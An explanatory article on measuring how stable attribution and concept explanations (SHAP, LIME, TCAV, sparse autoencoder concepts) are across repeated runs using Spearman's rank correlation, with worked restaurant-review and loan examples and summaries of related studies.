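# Measuring explanation stability with Spearman's rank correlation across repeated runs

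## Attribution scores, repeated runs and Spearman's correlation

An attribution method gives each part of a trained model's input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the output. Some methods score features, such as a word in a review or the income field on a loan application. Others score concepts, which are human-readable properties such as "striped" or "price". Many of these methods involve random sampling, so a second run on the same model and input returns somewhat different scores. Explanation stability is how closely the scores from repeated runs agree. A common way to measure it is to rank the items by score in each run and compute Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, between the rankings. ρ is 1 when two runs put the items in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

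### What an attribution score measures

The simplest way to measure a word's effect on a model's output is to remove the word and see how the output changes. If a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.65 without the word "delicious", then "delicious" scores 0.25. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution this way, as the model's output for the full text minus its output with one token (a word or a piece of one) replaced by a stand-in for absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that simulate removing features, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. These methods differ partly in how they define removal. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing value, so the method has to substitute something, such as a zero or a value drawn from other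 examples in the data.

Removing one item at a time gives wrong scores when items act together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a loan applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these raise the applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Replacing either of the two interacting items with an approved applicant's value removes all 4 points, so single removal credits the full 4 points to each of them.

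The Shapley value, which SHAP takes from game theory, avoids the double counting. To compute it, we start with every item absent, add the items back one at a time, and record how much each addition changes the output. An item's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the loan case, adding credit history changes the score by 0 in the half of the orders where it comes before credit use, and by 4 in the half where it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, and credit use also gets 2. Delinquency now ranks first with 3 and inquiries second with 2.5, whereas single removal would have ranked both below credit history and credit use.

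Orders that place the same items ahead of item i all give the same difference, so the average reduces to a sum over subsets. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the items in the subset S are present, and n for the number of items. The Shapley value of item i is

φᵢ = Σ w(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(s) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. With five items there are 16 such subsets. The empty one has weight 1/5, the four single-item subsets have 1/20 each, the six pairs 1/30 each, and so on, so that every subset size carries the same total weight.

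A concept is harder to remove than a word because it is not confined to one place in the input. For the restaurant-review benchmark *CEBaB* (2022), human editors rewrote reviews to change one concept and leave the others alone. One edit shortened "liked the restaurant a lot and loved the meal" to "I liked the restaurant a lot", which removed the opinion of the food. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), these edits expanded the collection from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts, with labels for food, service, ambiance and noise.

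Other methods locate the concept in the model's internal activations. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, trains a small linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations on examples of a concept ("stripes") from those on random examples. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept. The TCAV score for a class ("zebra") is the share of that class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the model's output for the class. Shapley values can also be applied to concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among a set of concepts for how well the whole set accounts for the model's predictions. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model with a built-in concept layer, so that its output is the sum of one contribution per concept plus a remainder.

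### Why a second run gives different scores

Computing exact Shapley values for n items requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets. That means 32 evaluations for five concepts, 16,384 for 14 items and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 101 items. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared estimation methods on problems with 14 and 101 items, using budgets of 1,440 and 11,126 evaluations.

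The basic estimator draws m subsets at random, measures how much adding the item to each one changes the output, and averages those changes. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs would approach the true value. Any single run will still be too high or too low, and the typical error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

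As a hypothetical example of how this affects a ranking, suppose that two items have true scores of 0.12 and 0.10, and that the sampled changes for each have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 independent draws per item, each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the gap between the true scores. A run would put the items in the wrong order about one time in three. With 2,500 draws per item, this would happen about one time in a hundred, but the run would take 25 times as much computation.

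SHAP scores can vary between runs even when the method evaluates all 32 subsets of five items, because it usually replaces absent features with sampled values. TCAV scores can vary because the method uses random reference examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Since 0.5 is the neutral value, the first run would suggest that the concept favours the class and the second that it has no consistent effect.

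How much the scores vary between runs depends heavily on the problem and the sampling budget. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained a classifier of Yelp restaurant reviews with KernelSHAP, a faster Shapley estimator, changing only the random seed between runs. With 200 sampled maskings of each review, ρ averaged 0.16 over pairs of runs. With 8,000, it averaged 0.63, and each review took about two minutes. Their explanation is that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and a small sample from a long text misses many of them. In contrast, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran SHAP on two tabular datasets, 50 times on each of 50 examples, and got the same scores every time, to the available decimal precision. They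 attributed this to the large sample size.

People mostly read the order of the scores rather than their values, so a small change in the scores can matter if it changes the order. Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a scientist who uses a model to predict disease risk from genetic profiles and picks the genes at the top of the list for further study. If a rerun changes the top of the list, the scientist studies different genes.

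US law requires a lender that turns down a consumer credit application to state its principal reasons, and the consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, comments that listing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Shanklin and colleagues describe a proposal by researchers at Wells Fargo to choose the reasons by Shapley value, grouping related features into factors and reporting the factors with the largest contributions. If those contributions are estimated by sampling, a rerun that swaps two factors on either side of the cut-off gives the applicant a different reason. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) concludes that a feature with a high but very unstable rank may not be suitable for a notice of these reasons.

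### From scores to ranks to ρ

To rank a run, sort the items by score and number them, with 1 for the largest. The comparison of two runs then rests on an ordinary correlation. For two lists of numbers x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's r is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r equals 1 when the paired values lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks instead of the scores.

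When no two items in a run share a score, there is a shortcut. Let d be the difference between an item's ranks in the two runs. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The shortcut works because both lists contain the same numbers, 1 to n, in different orders, so the squared deviations from the mean add up to n(n² − 1)/12 in each list. If a and b are an item's deviations in the two lists, then d = a − b, and expanding the square gives Σd² = n(n² − 1)/6 − 2Σab. Solving for Σab and dividing by n(n² − 1)/12 gives the shortcut, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

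In this example, a classifier reads restaurant reviews and predicts whether the rating is favourable, and a method scores five concepts: food, service, price, noise and location. The fictional scores below come from three runs, A, B and C, on the same model and review. The last four columns compare runs A and B.

| Concept | Run A | Run B | Run C | Rank in A | Rank in B | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
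| Food | .42 | .40 | .30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Service | .31 | .33 | .36 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Price | .12 | .09 | .11 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Noise | .10 | .11 | .10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Location | .03 | .04 | .05 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Price and noise change places between A and B, and the other three concepts keep theirs. The squared differences add up to 2. With n = 5, the denominator n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so

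ρ(A,B) = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The longer calculation gives the same answer. The mean rank is 3, so the deviations, in the order of the table, are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 in run A and −2, −1, 1, 0, 2 in run B. Their products add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9, and the squares in each list add up to 10, so the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9.

When items have equal scores, each gets the average of the positions they occupy, and Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on those ranks. Ties are common in practice. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around the input, and Goldwasser and Hooker note that its standard Python package by default gives nonzero weights to only a fixed number of features, so the rest tie at zero. If such a method keeps two of the five concepts, one run might rank food first and service second, while the next ranks food first and price second. In each run,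 the three zeros occupy positions 3, 4 and 5, so all get rank 4. Pearson's r on the ranks is 0.5. The shortcut would give 0.6, which is wrong because it assumes the spread of untied ranks.

### What the coefficient leaves out

Ranking ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In run A, price and noise differ by 0.02 and service and price by 0.19, yet each pair is one rank apart. Pearson's r on the raw scores of A and B is about 0.99, higher than ρ, because the two concepts that changed places had almost the same score in run A. Run C also has a ρ of 0.9 with run A, even though service has replaced food as the top-ranked concept.

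Because ρ ignores the sizes of the scores, it can also overstate the agreement between runs. Suppose another run produces scores of .90 for food, .05 for service, .03 for price, .015 for noise and .005 for location. The features are in the same order as in run A, so ρ is exactly 1. But food and service shared most of the credit in run A, while food has nearly all of it in the new run, so someone reading the scores would understand the model differently. Pearson's r between the two runs is about 0.80.

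More generally, ρ stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. Doubling every score in run B leaves ρ(A,B) at 0.9, and so does squaring them, since they are all positive. This scale invariance can be an advantage, and it is partly why Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) chose rank correlations in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They compared explanations before and after disturbing the input, rather than across reruns, but the arithmetic is the same.

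They also ranked features by the absolute size of the score. Anyone who reports ρ has to choose between signed scores and absolute sizes, because attribution scores can be negative. If price had scored −.35 in run A because the reviewer's complaints about the bill pulled the prediction down, it would rank last by signed score and second by absolute size. Absolute size is suitable for finding which concepts mattered most, but it hides changes of direction. If one run scored price at −.35 and another scored it at +.35, with everything else equal, ρ between the two runs would be 1.

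## What changes between runs and what is held fixed

The ρ of 0.9 between runs A and B comes from running one method twice on the same classifier and the same restaurant review. The same formula would also work if someone had retrained the classifier between runs, collected new example reviews for "service", or asked a language model twice which concepts matter, but a low value would mean something different in each case.

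In the narrowest sense, a rerun repeats the explanation method on the same model and input. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses this definition in an online catalogue of explanation metrics and adds that comparing reruns only matters for nondeterministic methods. But many studies change more than the explainer's random samples.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What a low ρ is evidence about |
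|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random samples | Model, input, concept definitions | A sample too small for the gaps between the scores |
| The model's training seed | Training data, method, input | Differences in what equally good models rely on |
| The data split | Method, training recipe | Dependence on the training examples, the explained examples, or both |
| The examples that define a concept | Model, method, input | A concept name that does not pick out one direction in the model |
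| The text a language model samples | Model, prompt | Variation in the model's answers |

### What each kind of rerun tests

When only the explainer's samples change, the model is the same in both runs and cannot cause the disagreement. A larger sample should raise ρ, as it did for the KernelSHAP runs on Yelp reviews. Both runs must sample from the same source, however. SHAP fills in absent features from a set of background examples, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that the choice of background is part of what a Shapley value means. Two random draws from the training data estimate the same value, but replacing one draw with a few cluster centres changes the value being estimated, so the second run no longer repeats the first.

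The runs also have to be independent. *XU-RS* (2026) scores the tokens of multiple-choice questions for a Llama language model, using three reference collections, and sums their absolute values within six sections of the prompt. It repeats the calculation with two other attribution seeds, and also compares the average over all three collections with the average over only two. It requires a median ρ of at least 0.90 between the section rankings. *XU-RS* notes that leaving out a collection does not give an independent replication, because the calculation reuses most of the same numbers. Even if the three collections gave unrelated scores with the same spread, the average of all three would have a Pearson's r of about 0.82 with the average of any two.

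A retrained model is a different function, so its attribution scores may change. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) ranked genes by attribution score for each training seed, converted the ranks to percentiles, and took the standard deviation of each gene's percentile across seeds. One method tested, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient of the output along a path from a baseline input to the real one. With a fixed baseline it involves no random sampling, so any variation comes from the models. On one of two gene networks, its median standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.11, depending on the group of genes, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings.

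These spreads can be converted roughly into ρ. If every gene's percentile has standard deviation s, the mean squared difference between two seeds' percentiles is 2s², compared with 1/6 for random orders, so ρ is about 1 − 12s². A spread of 0.10 corresponds to a ρ of 0.88. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, had spreads of 0.12 to 0.16 on the same network, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.7 to 0.8.

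A new data split changes both the examples used to train the model and the held-out examples that the method explains. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when both the split and the seed changed, compared with 23% when only the seed changed.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the explained examples, without training more models. It first compares explanations of one model on two non-overlapping samples of m held-out examples. If they disagree, the sample is a source of variation. It then compares explanations of two models on the same m examples, taken from the overlap between their held-out sets, so that only the models differ. Finally, it compares explanations of two models on non-overlapping samples, as in an ordinary rerun with a new split.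 The sample size m has to be the same throughout, because scores from fewer examples are noisier and noise alone lowers agreement. The paper measures agreement by the overlap between the top-ranked genes, but the design would work equally well with ρ.

Concept methods also depend on how the concept is defined. In TCAV, a different set of example images for "striped" may produce a different direction in the model's activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, found that directions learned for the same concept from different datasets can have low cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If ρ is low for this reason, more random sampling will not help, because the two runs measure the influence of different properties under the same name.

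With language models, the scores may be sampled text. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the importance of predictors for 20 target questions in repeated independent runs. Average Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.25 and 0.5. Agreement generally rose with size among the Llama models, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest average in its family. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the predictors in almost the same order across runs for some questions, but its rankings varied widely for others.

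The model generates these importance scores as text; they do not come from removing a predictor and measuring the change in output. Low agreement therefore shows that the scores depend on which words were randomly sampled, but it does not show how much each predictor affects the model. Similarly, when an attribution method explains a sampled response, two runs explain different outputs unless they score the same response.

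### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

Explainer randomness is the variation that comes from the explanation method's own sampling when the trained model is held fixed, while model randomness comes from retraining the model with another seed. According to Hwang and colleagues, stability studies often rerun the whole pipeline and report only the total variation, which leaves the cause unknown.

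Variation from the model and variation from the explainer need different remedies. Suppose the score for price has a standard deviation of 0.05 over full reruns, and the two sources are independent, so their variances add. Taking 100 times as many samples divides the explainer's standard deviation by ten. If the model contributes 0.04 and the explainer 0.03 (0.04² + 0.03² = 0.05²), the total only falls to 0.040, and nearly all the extra computation is wasted. If the model contributes 0.01 and the explainer 0.049, the total falls to 0.011.

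Giving each source of randomness its own seed makes it possible to test them separately. In Hwang and colleagues' protocol, a model seed controls training and model selection, and an explainer seed controls which 100 background examples SHAP uses. They first held one trained model fixed and tried five explainer seeds, then held the explainer's setting fixed and varied the model seed. Suppose ρ is 0.6 between full reruns. If ρ is 0.95 between explainer runs on one model, most of the disagreement comes from retraining. If ρ is also 0.6 between explainer runs on one model, explainer randomness is enough to account for the disagreement.

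Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement with metrics other than ρ. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, changing the model generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's background examples. On two datasets of about 45,000 rows, the explainer caused more. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models vary more when they have less training data.

KernelSHAP samples subsets of features as well as background examples, and the subset sampling is an easily overlooked source of randomness in this kind of test. Hwang and colleagues found that setting the seed for the subsets had no effect when the method could not evaluate them all. Their budget was 1,024 subsets, which covers every subset of ten features but only a small part of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features in the 988-row dataset. On that dataset, runs with a supposedly fixed explainer could still differ in their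 subsets. A simple check is to run the method twice with every seed unchanged and see whether ρ falls below 1, which would mean something is still varying.

Controlling all the seeds does not remove the explainer's error from a comparison between models. Two models may share the same 100 background examples, but the error from using only 100 can differ between them. To compare the models themselves, one can average each model's scores over many explainer seeds and compute ρ between the averages.

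### Altered inputs and different methods

Researchers also use ρ to compare explanations of slightly different inputs. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares the attribution scores for an image with those for a copy that has been rotated by 15 degrees, shifted by 20 pixels, brightened, compressed or altered with noise. The benchmark covers four attribution methods, four image classifiers and about 70,000 images. A low ρ here is evidence that the explanation is sensitive to changes in the input, and even a completely deterministic method can have one.

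An explanation should change when an alteration changes the predicted class, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar kept only the pairs where the class stayed the same. On average, they kept 34.5% of pairs for added noise and 30.9% for rotation, but only about 1% or fewer for the other three alterations. These rates are a rough guide at best, because the paper also gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the highest rates it lists for the five alterations would average only about 41%.

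Its Spearman figures need converting before anyone compares them with ρ from reruns. The benchmark rescales ρ to run from 0 to 1, using (ρ + 1)/2, and the published component scores match the published totals only if the Spearman column contains the rescaled values. The figures for ImageNet, converted back, are:

| Method | Published figure | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .966 | .93 |
| Integrated gradients | .603 | .21 |
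| LIME | .582 | .16 |
| GradientSHAP | .570 | .14 |

A published figure of 0.60 is a rather weak correlation, although it looks like moderate agreement. Grad-CAM does much better than the other methods, probably because it scores a coarse grid of 7 × 7 regions and then enlarges the result, which smooths out small changes.

Part of the disagreement arises because ρ compares scores at the same position in each map. If a dog moves when the image rotates and the high scores move with it, ρ falls even though the explanation still highlights the dog. LIME and GradientSHAP also use random samples, which can add to the disagreement. Running each method twice on the unaltered image would measure this effect.

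ρ can also compare different attribution methods on the same model and input. No randomness is necessary for a low value here, because the methods may measure different things. In the loan example from the previous section, removing features one at a time gives 4 points each to credit history and credit use, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. With average ranks for the ties, ρ between the two methods is −0.78. Yet each method, computed exactly, would have a ρ of 1 with itself on every rerun.

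### How a concept direction moves between runs

TCAV usually uses the same images of stripes in every run, but each run draws N new random images for the classifier to separate from them. This changes the classifier's boundary between the two groups, which changes the direction for "striped".

The mechanism is easiest to see in difference of means, a simple variant that computes the direction by averaging the model's activations over the concept examples and subtracting the average over the random examples. The concept average is the same in every run, so the direction varies only because the random average does. The random average is a mean of N independent draws, so its variance, and therefore the direction's, is the variance of a single draw divided by N.

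Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the same rate holds for logistic regression, one of the standard classifiers for TCAV. They kept the concept examples fixed and let N grow. Write β_N for the direction from N random examples and β_∞ for the direction it approaches. They showed that

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

where Σ is a fixed covariance matrix. With a further technical condition, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance by a factor of ten and the typical error by a factor of about 3.2.

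The proof assumes that the direction converges to a limit, that the random examples surround the concept's average in every direction, that the classifier's intercept behaves regularly as N grows, and that extreme activations are rare. In the paper's tests with N between 10 and 300 on images, tables, text and vision-language models, the variance fell at roughly the predicted rate. The limit β_∞ still depends on the concept examples, so another set of striped images could give a different direction even when this variance is small.

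The TCAV score can keep varying even when the concept's direction becomes steadier. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stopped falling as N increased. They attribute this largely to the score counting only whether each zebra image's output rises along the concept's direction, not by how much. A tiny change in direction can reverse the sign of an effect that is almost zero, but a small change makes no difference for an image whose output clearly rises or falls.

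Suppose 10 of 100 zebra images are borderline in this way. If their signs all flip together, the score changes by 0.10, even if the direction barely changes. The signs tend to be related because the same direction determines all of them. For images exactly on the borderline, no increase in N removes the problem, because even a tiny remaining error determines the sign.

Averaging scores over s independent runs reduces the variance to 1/s of that of a single run. Dividing a fixed budget of 2,000 random images into more, smaller sets made the average TCAV score more stable. The paper recommends several runs with a modest N for ranking concepts, and a single run with a large N when the direction itself is needed, for example to steer a model. If the reported ranking comes from an average of ten runs, the relevant ρ is the one between two such averages.

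Sharing the same random images across all the concepts in a run can also affect ρ. With difference of means, each direction is the concept's average minus the same random average, so the random average cancels out of the difference between two concepts' effects on one image. If the directions are not rescaled, the order of the concepts by raw effect on that image is the same in every run, even though each effect varies. If each concept has its own random images, the random averages differ and no longer cancel, so ρ can be lower. The cancellation does not carry over to TCAV scores, because they only count the signs of the effects.

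Comparing the concept directions directly can show whether differences between them cause a low ρ. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained each concept direction several times under different initial conditions and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. They treated the stability of the attribution scores separately because the scores also depend on the model's gradients, which can change sharply with small changes in the input. If the directions agree closely but the TCAV scores do not, borderline images are a likely explanation.

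### Matching learned concepts

In TCAV a person names the concepts, so "striped" in one run corresponds to "striped" in the next. Other methods learn their concepts from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then interpret the directions as concepts. The order of the directions in the dictionary is arbitrary. Concept 17 in one run may correspond to concept 4,052 in another, or to none, so researchers have to match the concepts across runs before computing ρ.

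The usual approach computes the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two runs learn three concepts each, with these similarities:

| | Run B, concept 1 | Run B, concept 2 | Run B, concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
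| Run A, food | .96 | .12 | .10 |
| Run A, service | .15 | .88 | .20 |
| Run A, price | .08 | .35 | .14 |

The best pairing matches food with concept 1, service with concept 2 and price with concept 3, for a total similarity of 1.98. The matches for food and service are convincing. Price is matched with concept 3 only because no other concept is left, so a ρ over all three pairs would compare the rank of price with the rank of an unrelated concept. Matching each concept to its nearest neighbour instead would pair both service and price with concept 2, which cannot hold two places in a ranking. A minimum similarity of 0.7 would remove the bad match, but it would leave only two pairs, and ρ would no longer reflect that run B has no concept for price.

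Bad matches are common in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Each concept has one vector for detecting it (the encoder) and one for adding it back to the activations (the decoder). They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately, and counted a concept as shared if both matchings paired it with the same concept at a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of concepts were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, whose dictionary was also larger.

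The rest were "orphans", matched with relatively unrelated concepts. In one case, a concept for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations was matched, with a similarity of 0.10, with one that responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. The court-citation concept had a clear and accurate description, so what was missing from the other run was not just noise. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the concepts still appeared in only one run.

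Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from the language model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a concept in one autoencoder had a similar direction in 75% of the others. They matched concepts by nearest neighbour with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and the Hungarian algorithm selected almost the same set of matched concepts. Their result does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's, because their criterion was looser, using only the decoder, and they studied a different model and dictionary.

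Their results also suggest that information can be present in a run even when a concept has no match there. The unstable concepts were mostly narrow ones, such as fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. For example, a direction that mixes three perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would fail the 0.7 threshold even though the three together contain it completely.

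The choice of similarity measure can also introduce errors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of cosine similarity, so directions that point opposite ways count as a good match. This may be reasonable for finding which directions recur. But if the ranking uses signed attribution scores, the same concept could appear at the top of one list and at the bottom of the other.

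### Retraining the dictionary and the selector separately

One way to avoid matching is to keep the dictionary fixed. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in one part of their tests in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They explained a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. The model stayed the same in all the tests described here, unless stated otherwise. Their method has two stages. The first learns a dictionary of 1,280 concepts, each combining a few clinical variables with periods of time. One, for example, captures severe metabolic acidosis through low carbon dioxide and negative base excess in the blood. The second stage trains a selector that scores how important the concepts are to each patient's prediction.

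The dictionary was first retrained with five seeds, and the results were matched. Then one dictionary was held fixed, and only the selector was retrained with five seeds.

| Retrained part | Measure | Between seeds | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Cosine similarity of variable weights | .735 | .029 |
| Dictionary | Pairs sharing at least two of their top three variables | 82.4% | 0.8% |
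| Dictionary | Correlation of activation strength across patients | .361 | .083 |
| Dictionary | Similarity of timing | .731 | .398 |
| Selector only | Overlap of the 64 top concepts | .708 | .026 |
| Selector only | Spearman's ρ of importance scores | .870 | about 0 |

The ρ of 0.87 is an average over patients and pairs of seeds. Every selector scored the same concepts, so no matching error could affect ρ. The overlap figure is the number of concepts in both top-64 lists divided by the number in either, so 0.708 means about 53 of the 64 concepts were the same. Two random lists would share about three.

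The baselines for the dictionary need more care because the matching itself can create similarity. Several concepts may involve the same variables but respond at different times, so a match based on variables alone can pair concepts that never occur together. Yeo and colleagues therefore started with the Hungarian algorithm, then chose, from candidates with similar variables, the one whose timing agreed best. Choosing the best of several candidates would produce some agreement in timing even among unrelated concepts, so the random baseline runs the same search over the same number of randomly chosen candidates. It reaches 0.398, which makes the 0.731 for timing less impressive than it would be with a baseline near zero.

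Matched concepts across dictionaries mostly involve the same variables but respond only partly to the same patients (correlation 0.361). A new dictionary therefore changes what the selector ranks, so 0.87 does not measure the stability of the whole method.

Yeo and colleagues retrained both stages together with three seeds but did not report ρ for that test. They measured how well one run's ranking recovered the other's top 64 concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.401, against 0.074 for random matches. This measure is on a different scale from ρ, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.401 does not show a loss of correlation. When they also changed the underlying prediction model, comparing it with four alternatives, the same measure fell to between 0.089 and 0.163, against a random baseline of 0.055. The matched concepts still involved similar variables, but their importance differed greatly between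 models.

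## Turning several runs into one stability figure

Three runs give three pairs to compare. In the restaurant example, ρ is 0.9 both between runs A and B and between A and C. Between B and C, food and service swap places, as do price and noise, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The usual summary is the mean pairwise ρ, the average over all pairs, which here is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.867.

Most studies explain many cases, such as reviews, loan applicants or images, so there is a second average to take. The full procedure is:

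1. Choose whether to rank by signed score or by absolute size.
2. Within each case, rank the items separately for each run.
3. Compute ρ for every pair of runs on that case. R runs give R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so five runs give 10 pairs and 100 runs give 4,950.
4. Average over the pairs to get one figure for the case.
5. Average over the cases.

Spearman's ρ is undefined for any pair of runs in which one gives every item the same score, so it helps to state how many pairs the average leaves out.

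### Signed scores or absolute sizes

Two items are enough to show how much the choice in step 1 can matter. With only two, as *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, the correlation only depends on which one ranks higher, so ρ is either 1 or −1. Here are two hypothetical pairs of runs:

| | Food | Price | ρ from signed scores | ρ from absolute sizes |
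|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | .20 | −.35 | | |
| Run 2 | .20 | .35 | −1 | 1 |
| Run 3 | .30 | −.31 | | |
| Run 4 | .31 | −.30 | 1 | −1 |

Either signed or absolute ranking can be the stricter choice, depending on the runs. Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the sign of the score for price, so ranking by absolute size misses the difference. Runs 3 and 4 are almost identical and have the same signed order, but their absolute order flips because the two sizes differ by only 0.01.

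Hwang and colleagues ranked features by absolute score in their SHAP reruns. If ρ is high for absolute scores but low for signed scores, some items are probably changing sign between runs, and counting the sign changes per item will show which ones.

Ties can also distort the ranks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ranked the values in each image's attribution map by "double argsort", which sorts the list twice. Without a correction for ties, this method gives equal scores different ranks, often according to their position in the list. In the earlier example, one run keeps food and service, the next keeps food and price, and all other concepts score zero. If tied concepts share their average rank, ρ is 0.5. If the code breaks ties by the order food, service, price, noise, location, ρ is 0.9 when it sorts from high to low and 0.1 when it sorts from low to high.

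### Ranking within each case or across all of them

It is also possible to put the scores from every case into one long list per run and compute a single ρ. This pooled figure answers a different question, as two reviews with three concepts each can show:

| | Food | Service | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1, first run | .50 | .40 | .30 |
| Review 1, second run | .30 | .40 | .50 |
| Review 2, first run | .05 | .04 | .03 |
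| Review 2, second run | .03 | .04 | .05 |

Within each review, the second run reverses the order of the first, so ρ is −1 for each review. Pooling all six scores gives a ρ of 0.54, because in both runs every score in review 1 is larger than every score in review 2. The pooled figure mixes agreement about which concepts matter with agreement about which reviews have large scores. Someone who wants an explanation of one review needs only the first.

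Another option is to average each concept's scores over all the cases and then rank the averages. This measures the stability of a global ranking, which is the right target for a scientist choosing genes from a whole dataset. The resulting figure can be much higher than the within-case figure because independent sampling errors in different cases tend to cancel, but that doesn't help someone who needs a single case explained, such as a rejected loan applicant.

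The average over cases can also hide a lot of variation. A figure of 0.8 could mean that ρ is close to 0.8 for every review, or that it is 1 for four-fifths of them and 0 for the rest, so the spread is worth reporting as well.

### Origins in feature selection

Mean pairwise ρ has a longer history in feature selection, where an algorithm picks the genes or words that a classifier will use. In *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006) wanted to show biomedical experts how much the selected features depended on the training sample, because the experts would go on to study those features in the laboratory. They ran each algorithm on the ten overlapping training sets of a tenfold cross-validation and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs of results. They used Pearson's r for scores, Spearman's ρ for ranks and a measure of overlap for selected sets. For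 linear classifiers, they measured importance by the absolute or squared coefficients.

The three measures could disagree widely. When one algorithm scored 2,000 genes in a colon-cancer dataset, the average was 0.76 for Pearson's r, 0.11 for ρ and 0.49 for the overlap of the top ten. This is probably because a few high-scoring genes largely determine Pearson's r, while ρ depends equally on the order of all 2,000. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar disagreement. The overlap of the top 100 features was between 0.38 and 0.49 for every method tested, but Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.16 to 0.74.

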